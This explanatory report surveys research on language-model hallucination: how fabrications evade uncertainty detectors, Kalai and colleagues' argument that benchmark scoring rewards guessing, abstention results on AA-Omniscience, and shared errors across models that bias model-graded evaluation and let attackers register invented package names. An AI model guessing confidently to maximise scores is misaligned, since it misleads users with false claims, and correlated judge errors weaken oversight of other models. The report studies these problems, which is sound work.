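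When a fabrication begins, the model's own uncertainty about the next token rises sharply, then loses half of that rise within a single token. The variance takes about three to five tokens to lose half of its rise. The model therefore soon writes confidently again, while the larger model's predictions still differ from what it is writing.

Chakrabarti then ran the larger model alongside the smaller one and adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average difference fixed. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. Increasing the variance in the Qwen3 and OLMo models gave no such benefit, which supports the explanation. However, the figures are for each model's best setting, chosen after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. Chakrabarti describes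 the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, and using the method requires access to a stronger model.

A further test adjusted only the words between two consecutive fabrications, and 21–60% of the second fabrications disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test included only cases in which the second claim was already unsupported. Any change that made the model write something different would have turned some of those into true claims.

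### Fabrications that a detector flags less strongly

Some automatic detectors look for signs that a model is unsure. One method, semantic entropy, samples many answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. If the model keeps giving the same false answer, the score will be low and the detector may miss the error.

Chakrabarti tested this on unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models, using 25 answers to each prompt. Fabrications that directly followed the first one in an unbroken run scored 28–34% lower than the first. They were also nearly four times as common (about 10,900 compared with 2,858). A detector of this kind may therefore flag the start of a false passage more strongly than the rest.

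Scores for the first fabrication also fell with size, from 0.365 in the smallest of the four models to 0.255 in the largest. That fits the idea that larger models make more confident errors. But the comparison doesn't include scores for true claims, so it doesn't show whether a detector could tell false claims from true ones. If larger models are also more consistent when they are right, a fabrication's lower score could still stand out from the scores for true claims. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and all the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

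### Whether people catch fewer errors

A detector's scores don't measure what a human reader would notice. The errors of more capable models may be harder for people to see, partly because the errors that remain are often single wrong details in otherwise accurate answers, as in *KGHaluBench*.

Summaries of research have a similar problem. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee in which chatbots often turned a limited finding into a broader one. Newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did this more than older ones. A reader would notice only by checking the original article. The study compares newer models with older ones, though, so it doesn't show that size is responsible.

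People's trust in a model may matter more than the errors themselves. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes, and that they may stop checking altogether if it is right often enough. If they stop checking, a larger model's errors could go unnoticed even if they were no more convincing than a small model's.

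The LongFact++ results suggest how much more convincing a larger model's errors would have to be to outweigh its lower error rate. Over whole answers, about 63% of claims from the smallest Qwen3 model were unsupported, compared with 25% from the largest. If readers missed 40% of the small model's errors, the top of the range in Zhou and colleagues' study, they would believe about 25 false claims in every 100. They would believe no more than that from the largest model, even if they missed every error it made. But careful readers who missed only 10% of the small model's errors would believe about six false claims in 100. If they switched to the largest model and stopped checking, they would believe 25.

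## The view that training incentives matter more than size

A model of any size can guess or decline when it lacks the information to answer a question. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models guess because developers train them to score well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. On this view, larger models can answer more questions correctly, but they will keep giving false answers to others until developers reward them for declining.

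### Why predicting text produces false facts

The argument starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. A date usually follows the words "her birthday is", so a good predictor supplies one even when the person's birthday never appeared in its training text. The model has no information favouring one day over another, so it spreads its probability across the calendar, and any date it produces has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a name to a date of birth, so Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts.

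They make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. They mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. A statement passes as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

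|*V*| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, as the gap between how often real text and the model's own text pass the cut-off. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones may sort nearly half of them wrongly, and its error rate in writing will then be close to 100%.

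Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such errors should be. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. The model has to guess those missing items, so the estimate doesn't imply that models forget whatever they read only once.

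The result applies to well-calibrated pre-trained models of any size. A program that answered questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would imitate the training text poorly, because people seldom decline to finish a sentence in that text. Post-training can teach a model to decline more often than they do.

### Why guessing pays

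Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after post-training because of how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give credit for a right answer but no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

If *p* is the chance that a model's best guess is right, guessing on one of these nine tests scores *p* points on average, and declining to answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the average score, however small *p* is. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know will gain about ten points and give about 3,640 false answers.

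Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. With 75% it costs three (the paper has two, which is a slip), and with 90% it costs nine. At the 75% threshold, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

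Some earlier tests also had penalties, but their instructions seldom stated them. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They also want to change the established tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination, because a developer whose model gains points by guessing on dozens of tests has little reason to give up those points to do better on one. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

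### Knowledge and guessing in 2025

AA-Omniscience does penalise wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system built on GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. One question is about which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case. They removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. They gave the models they tested no search tools and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

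Another model then graded each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A partly correct answer neither gains nor loses points, but the question counts as one the tested model didn't get right.

The data in the first three columns below come from Jackson and colleagues, except for Gemini 3 Pro, whose data come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The last two columns are derived from the first three.

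| Model, late 2025 | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave far more correct answers than Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also almost twice as many wrong ones. Its conditional rate matched those of two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, even though its accuracy was higher. Google had apparently given the new model more knowledge without making it more likely to decline when it lacked the correct answer.

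Jackson and colleagues found that among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, accuracy rose with size but conditional rates didn't consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models. They also found that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional rate was only 51%.

These results support the claim that making a model larger doesn't stop it from guessing, but the cautious models aren't more trustworthy in every sense. When Haiku did answer, it gave wrong answers more often than Gemini 3 Pro did.

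### The standings in December 2026

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed those it had published and added new ones, so scores aren't comparable with those from 2025.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, have the lowest conditional rates, both 4%, but Carbon's is for its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, Carbon's rate is 11% and its accuracy is 58%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

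The table also shows the results with Kalai and colleagues' penalties applied. Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis. The numbers of wrong answers, Fable's conditional rate and Opus's accuracy are approximations calculated from the others.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
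| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.5 | 11% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable is clearly best if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If it does three times as much harm, Fable and the two Gemini models are about equal. If it does nine times as much, Argon is best and Fable does worse than a model that declines every question. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because Jackson and colleagues didn't state a penalty in their instructions, and Fable might decline more often if it were told that a mistake would lose nine points.

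The change at Google is good evidence that developers can reduce guessing. Its leading model had a conditional rate of 88% in late 2025, and less than a year later Argon's was 4%. The new questions are unlikely to explain a difference that large, especially since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50% on them. What Google changed is less clear. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that the company launched Carbon without a technical report or parameter count.

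### Each model misses different questions

Conditional rates leave out the questions a model got right. Fable's rate therefore covers only the 21% of questions that were hardest for it, while Argon's covers 52%, including many that Fable could answer.

This can make a model look worse when it has only improved. For example, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50 has a conditional rate of 10 out of 60, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its conditional rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, although it has made no new mistakes.

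The same effect weakens the 2025 finding about size, because a flat conditional rate doesn't show that size has no effect on caution. Larger models may have become better at declining any given question, but they also answered more of the easier ones correctly, leaving a harder set. A model could also have partial knowledge of the remaining questions, which would make it more likely to guess.

However, selection can't explain the gap between Fable and Argon, because Argon was much less likely to give a wrong answer on the same questions. Fable failed to get 21 questions right and gave wrong answers to 12 of them. Argon gave about two wrong answers per 100 questions on the whole test, so it can't have given more than two on those 21.

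The problem now affects a prominent leaderboard, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines scores for general ability and gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the conditional rate a weight of 5%. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since declining to answer can now improve a model's position. But if a model with Fable's results replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 because its conditional rate would rise from 57% to 60%. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem because a right answer always adds to the score.

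### Whether small models can know their limits

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to be large to avoid hallucinating, because being well calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. They give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

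LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, has a conditional rate of 8% on the current test, the third lowest of any model. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 8% of all questions, fewer than Fable did.

This shows that a small model can avoid stating falsehoods, but not that it can separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. A model that declined every question would state no falsehoods either. A better test would be whether the model answers most of the questions it could get right and declines most of the others. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by asking the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds. As the threshold rises, a model that can separate them should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right.

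The Māori example also implies that a model with some knowledge of a subject can be more likely to give a wrong answer than a model with none. This may help explain why medium-sized and large models sometimes guess more than small ones, though differences in training could produce the same pattern.

### What reasoning changes

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, which helps with mistakes that more careful work can fix. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one.

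However, a model can't use reasoning to work out a birthday it never learned. If training gives a point for a right final answer and nothing for declining, it also rewards the model for guessing when its reasoning fails. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses such rewards, can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pre-training but less well after reinforcement learning.

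OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, guessed on almost every item in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compare it with a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that year.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning doesn't by itself make a model guess. Their accuracy is also nearly the same, so the selection effect should be small. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

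In current models, the amount of reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on the conditional rate. Carbon's rises from 4% at its medium setting to 11% at high. Fable's accuracy rises from 77% at its high setting to 79% at its maximum, according to Artificial Analysis, while its conditional rate stays at about 57%. Each model has the same parameters at every setting, so size can't explain Carbon's increase.

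### What abstaining costs

A model that declines more often will lose some right answers, because some of its guesses would have been correct. How many it loses depends on how confident it was in the answers it withholds. If a well-calibrated model answers only when it is at least 50% confident, it avoids at least one wrong answer for every right one it gives up. If it must be at least 90% confident, it may give up as many as nine right answers to avoid one mistake. At either threshold, it loses almost no right answers by declining to guess birthdays.

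The SimpleQA comparison looks more like the birthday case. Per 100 questions, the newer model answered 51 fewer than the older one, with 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. However, OpenAI didn't train the same model in two ways. The newer model might have been capable of more right answers than the older one, in which case declining to answer reduced its right answers by more than two per 100.

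Li's estimates for Claude Opus suggest a larger loss of accuracy. Li attributes the drop in estimated size between versions 4.5 and 4.8 to the later version more often declining to answer. On Li's trend linking size to accuracy, that drop corresponds to about nine points of accuracy. This figure is rough, since the later version may differ in other ways too.

It is even harder to estimate how many correct answers Argon misses by being cautious. It gets 31 fewer questions right per 100 than Fable, but some of those are questions it couldn't have answered correctly and others are ones it could have but declined to answer. Separating the two would require rerunning the same questions with an instruction to guess and counting how many more Argon got right.

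### False beliefs that a model holds with confidence

A confidence threshold prevents a model from stating a false claim only if the model's confidence in that claim is below the threshold. A model that is 95% confident in a false claim will still state it when the threshold is 90%. Asking the question again won't expose the mistake if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem leaves this problem aside by assuming that the training text contains no errors. They acknowledge that real training text contains errors and that models copy some of them, although post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, has no separate notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it treats a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of text from which the training data come.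 Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia isn't hallucinating when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes, even though it misinforms the user.

Penalizing wrong answers during training can correct a model's errors, but it does much less about errors that no training question tests or that the developer shares.

Argon's results suggest that confident false beliefs are uncommon on AA-Omniscience. Argon gives two wrong answers per 100 questions, and if it answers whenever it is confident, such beliefs could account for roughly that many at most. But the test covers specialist details, where a model is more likely to have no answer than to be sure of a wrong one. Confident false beliefs could be much more common on subjects where the training text repeats a popular mistake, and teaching a model to say "I don't know" would do little to reduce them.

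## The view that capable models make the same mistakes

A second model can expose a mistake that the first one makes confidently, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. On this view, second opinions from other models become less useful as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes but have many of them in common.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The broadest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard gave them 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM gave them 71 models, including many closed ones, and 14,042 questions with four options. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes matched 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairings by hand for comparison.

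When two models on Hugging Face both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picking would predict. In the resume test, where an error is the gap between a model's rating and a person's, the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

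Random picking is a weak baseline, because people who write such questions choose wrong options that look right. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. On those questions, a user who checked one model against the other would almost never have seen a different answer.

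### What makes a pair agree

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much agreement changes with each feature of a pair of models when the other features stay fixed. The table gives these changes in percentage points. Each of the last two rows is the sum of Kim and colleagues' separate estimates for the two models. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
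|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture (network design) | +7.6 | no data |
| Sizes one standard deviation further apart | −2 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both one standard deviation larger than average | +0.3 | no data |

On HELM, high accuracy raises agreement between models about six times as much as coming from the same company does. Agreement also depends on both models being accurate. On Hugging Face, a pair with one model well above average and one equally far below agrees about two points less than an average pair.

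Among equally accurate models, size has little effect on how many errors they share. But larger models are usually more accurate, so scaling can still increase shared errors by raising accuracy. The features in the regression explain only 61% of the variation on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face.

In the resume test, more accurate models again agreed more, but the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from zero in 190 pairs. Kim and colleagues used the models' ratings to simulate hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model to pick its top quarter, about 20% got none, though some of those were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should have turned down. In a second simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models, even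 though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Allowing for chance

Agreement when both wrong doesn't depend on how often both models are wrong, and it ignores how confident they were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that includes both:

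CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 70 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49 questions and both be wrong on nine. With three wrong options to choose from, they would give the same wrong answer on three of those nine, so they would agree on 52% of the questions by chance.

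Now suppose they are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and that they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20. Observed agreement is 72%, and CAPA is (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.42. CAPA would be 0.58 if they gave the same wrong answer on all 20, and 0.17 if they never did. An older measure, error consistency, is 0.52 in all three cases because it counts only whether the models are right or wrong together.

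For each question, the full version of CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, then adds up the products to measure their agreement. If one model splits its probability 51–49 between two options and the other splits it 49–51, their agreement is about 50%, although their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer couldn't produce the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions, it rose in all 14 subjects.

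CAPA can rise when models become more confident, even if their top choices stay the same. If two models both prefer option B, their measured agreement is much higher when each gives B a 90% probability than when each gives it 40%. More capable models may be more confident, but the trend also appeared when Goel and colleagues counted only each model's top choice, so confidence can't explain all of it. Another measure, which compares the models' probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

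The two studies are also not fully independent, because both used the same Hugging Face leaderboard. HELM is the main separate source, and more accurate models also agreed with each other more there.

### Whether the trend continues in 2026

The models in those studies date from early 2025 or before. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models, the average error correlation was 0.38 on MMLU-Pro and 0.46 on a mix of easier tests. The correlation for pairs from the same provider was only slightly higher than for other pairs on MMLU-Pro (0.40 compared with 0.38) and somewhat higher on the easier mix (0.53 compared with 0.46).

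Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them missed the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models would predict about 2.3%, but the size of that gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number. Chen's results show that current models still share many errors, but without a comparison with older models, they can't show whether the overlap is growing.

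*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) examined whether models' judgements about texts are becoming more similar. It did not measure factual errors. Newly released models agreed with three leading models at least as much as the study had predicted. But agreement did not increase across a series of releases from one company over a few months, and the paper describes its two-year trend as suggestive.

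Models also agree more when they make fewer mistakes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google score transcripts of company calls, then repeated the exercise with 2026 models. The correlation between the two models' counts of specific items rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The 2026 models were also much better at counting the length of a transcript, so at least some of the extra agreement came from greater accuracy.

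Small models also share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 using methods less sensitive to extreme values. The upward trend is therefore fairly well supported for models up to about 2024, but for current models the evidence supports little beyond substantial overlap.

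### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and shared mistakes distort the grades. Suppose the judge grades a model's answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would mark its other 20 answers wrong. A weaker model that gets 60 right could score 65. It might lose five points on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, but gain ten on questions where both give the same wrong answer.

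Kim and colleagues found that, on both leaderboards, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. The study's method makes some of this unavoidable, because it uses the judge's own answers as the answer key. In practice, a judge might recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have produced.

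In a test closer to normal use, Goel and colleagues had 39 models give free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Nine judge models then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since the better models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

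Using a model as a judge can reverse the ranking of two others. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Using a judge from another company may not avoid the problem. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links shared errors to judges that approve wrong answers, and finds shared errors among models with no common lineage.

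Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on data labeled by smaller ones. The larger models improved less on tasks where the two models' errors were more similar, although this correlation weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy between the models.

### Invented content in open-ended answers

On a multiple-choice test, every model has the same few wrong answers to choose from. When models write their own answers, they can be wrong in far more ways, so their made-up answers should match less often.

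An academic reference is much more likely to be real if two models produce it separately. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references and searched for each one in three databases. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave. Naser may understate how much the errors have in common, because most of the false references closely resembled real ones, and two garbled versions of the same title count as separate inventions. But a user who compared the two versions would still see that they differed.

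The evidence on software packages is less reassuring, because different models sometimes invent the same ones. A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected nearly 200,000 coding responses from five recent models and found 2,282 invented package names. On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either had invented. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

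Those 104 names are under 5% of the invented names but account for 42% of the mentions (2,699 of about 6,360). Although most invented names aren't shared by all five models, the most frequent ones tend to be. An attacker can register one of these shared names as a package containing malicious code, which would reach users of all five models.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found a similar split in the programming language Rust. 55% of the invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with only 25% of the other invented items, which depended more on the particular request.

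An older experiment suggests that models can agree about things that have no right answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had one model write a four-option question about a made-up concept, in physics for example, and mark one option as correct. Another model then picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the second model picked the marked option 86% of the time, despite never seeing the paragraph.

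Ordinary test-taking explains some of this. After writing a paragraph, most models made the marked option the longest of the four in over half their questions. But always choosing the longest option wouldn't reach 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess. The models seem to share habits in how they write and answer questions, which is different from sharing a false belief about the world.

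The same caution applies to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models for metaphors about time and found mostly rivers and weavers. Metaphors can't be false, so their similarity doesn't show that models make the same mistakes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also disputes the similarity. It found a long tail of other metaphors in the same data, and 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity just because they answered the same prompt.

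### Possible causes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same errors and have the same gaps. Churilov suggests that some invented package names come from tutorials that call a real package by an informal name. Others may come from applying a naming convention too widely. For example, @ember/service is a module in the Ember web framework, but programmers can't install it separately because it comes inside Ember's main package. Many models can also learn a popular misconception, like the one about broken mirrors, from the text they share.

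If shared sources matter, the question should predict an error better than the model does. *Refusing the Impossible* found that the particular coding request explained more than twice as much of the variation in hallucinations as the model did. Models went along with 94% of requests involving fictional JavaScript packages but only 33% of those involving fictional Java features. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* gave 16 models 874 questions from Polish medical exams. The models' results correlated at 0.39–0.58 with one another but only 0.09–0.13 with people's results, so models and people mostly found different questions hard. None of these studies varied the training text, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

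Models may also learn from each other, since public text now includes a lot of chatbot output and some developers deliberately train on other models' answers. In the experiment with made-up concepts, GPT-NeoX 20B, which predates ChatGPT, couldn't guess the marked options, but Mistral 7B could, even before instruction tuning (training to follow requests). This is consistent with newer models having absorbed chatbot text, but Mistral 7B was also better in other ways. Churilov found the largest overlap in package names, 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, but couldn't tell whether it came from shared training data or similar naming habits.

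The evidence about instruction tuning is more direct. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among models without instruction tuning. For example, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 before instruction tuning to 0.17 after it. This may be because companies use similar examples at this stage. But instruction tuning can also make a model more confident, which would raise CAPA by itself.

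Goel and colleagues doubt that a different architecture would make models much less alike, based on their results for Falcon3 Mamba, which isn't a transformer like most language models. But their own figures suggest that it may help more than they expect. The instruction-tuned Mamba model had a CAPA of 0.07 with Llama 3.1 8B, less than half the 0.17 for Falcon's transformer. They tested only a few models, though, so other differences in training could be responsible.

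Another hypothesis is that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. Gorbett and colleagues tested part of this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. The probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for errors in the models' written answers, so the overlap doesn't come only from how models phrase their answers. But the researchers fitted the probes to labelled claims, which could itself cause some of the shared errors, and the result doesn't show that the overlap grows with capability.

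Some of the apparent convergence may come from the tests instead of the models. Errors in an answer key would cause accurate models to be marked wrong on the same questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also found that much of the excess correlation between models' errors disappears after accounting for how hard each question is.

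## Is the correlation real or produced by the tests?

Most of the evidence that models share errors comes from multiple-choice tests, so the tests could be producing some of the overlap. Even a few questions with wrong answer keys can create overlap.

### What a few wrong keys can do

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key marks a wrong option as correct on 30 of them. Two models take the test and make independent errors, each equally likely to be any of the three wrong options.

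If each model has a true error rate of 40%, both err on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the 970 correctly labelled questions, or about 155. They choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or about 52.

On the 30 mislabelled questions, a model gets credit only if it chooses the wrong option that the key marks as correct, which has a probability of 0.4/3, or 13%. Both models therefore count as wrong on 0.87 × 0.87 = 75% of these questions, or about 22.5. Their answers match on about 12 of those, usually because both gave the true answer.

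In total, both models count as wrong on about 178 questions and give the same answer on about 64 of them, or 36%. With a correct key the share would be 33%, so the 30 questions with wrong keys have little effect here, though they have a large effect for more accurate models.

| True error rate of each model | 40% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled questions that both miss | 155.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
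| Same answer on those | 51.7 | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| Mislabelled questions on which both count as wrong | 22.5 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| Same answer on those | 11.9 | 19.5 | 27.1 |
| Agreement when both wrong | 36% | 50% | 89% |
| CAPA, from top choices only | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The better models appear to make much more similar mistakes, although their errors are unrelated. At a 5% error rate, they share so few real errors that mislabelled questions account for nearly all the errors they appear to share.

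CAPA, the chance-adjusted measure that Goel and colleagues proposed, would be zero in every column if the answer keys were right. Wrong keys raise it because CAPA calculates chance agreement from each model's measured accuracy. Wrong keys make that accuracy too low, so ordinary agreement on true answers looks like more than chance.

### How many keys are wrong

The HELM questions come from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had experts recheck a sample and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, including unclear wording, several right answers and wrong answer keys. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong key in 33%. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found a lower rate in a smaller sample. It matched 373 of its questions to the experts' labels, and nine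 of them (2.4%) had flaws.

The Hugging Face questions come from a harder successor to MMLU, which *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced with up to ten options per question. There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of its error rate. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* says an audit of three tests, including MMLU-Pro, found flaws in up to 12% of questions. But the summary is anonymous, and the 12% may be for one of the other two tests.

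Wrong answer keys wouldn't explain the Hugging Face result, even if they affected 12% of questions. The models there made many real errors. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored only 51% on the MMLU-Pro questions that Goel and colleagues used for their judging test. With ten options and a true error rate of 50%, independent models would give the same wrong answer on 11% of the questions they both missed. Wrong keys on 3% of questions would raise this to 13%, and wrong keys on 12% would raise it to 18%, still well below the 42% that Kim and colleagues found.

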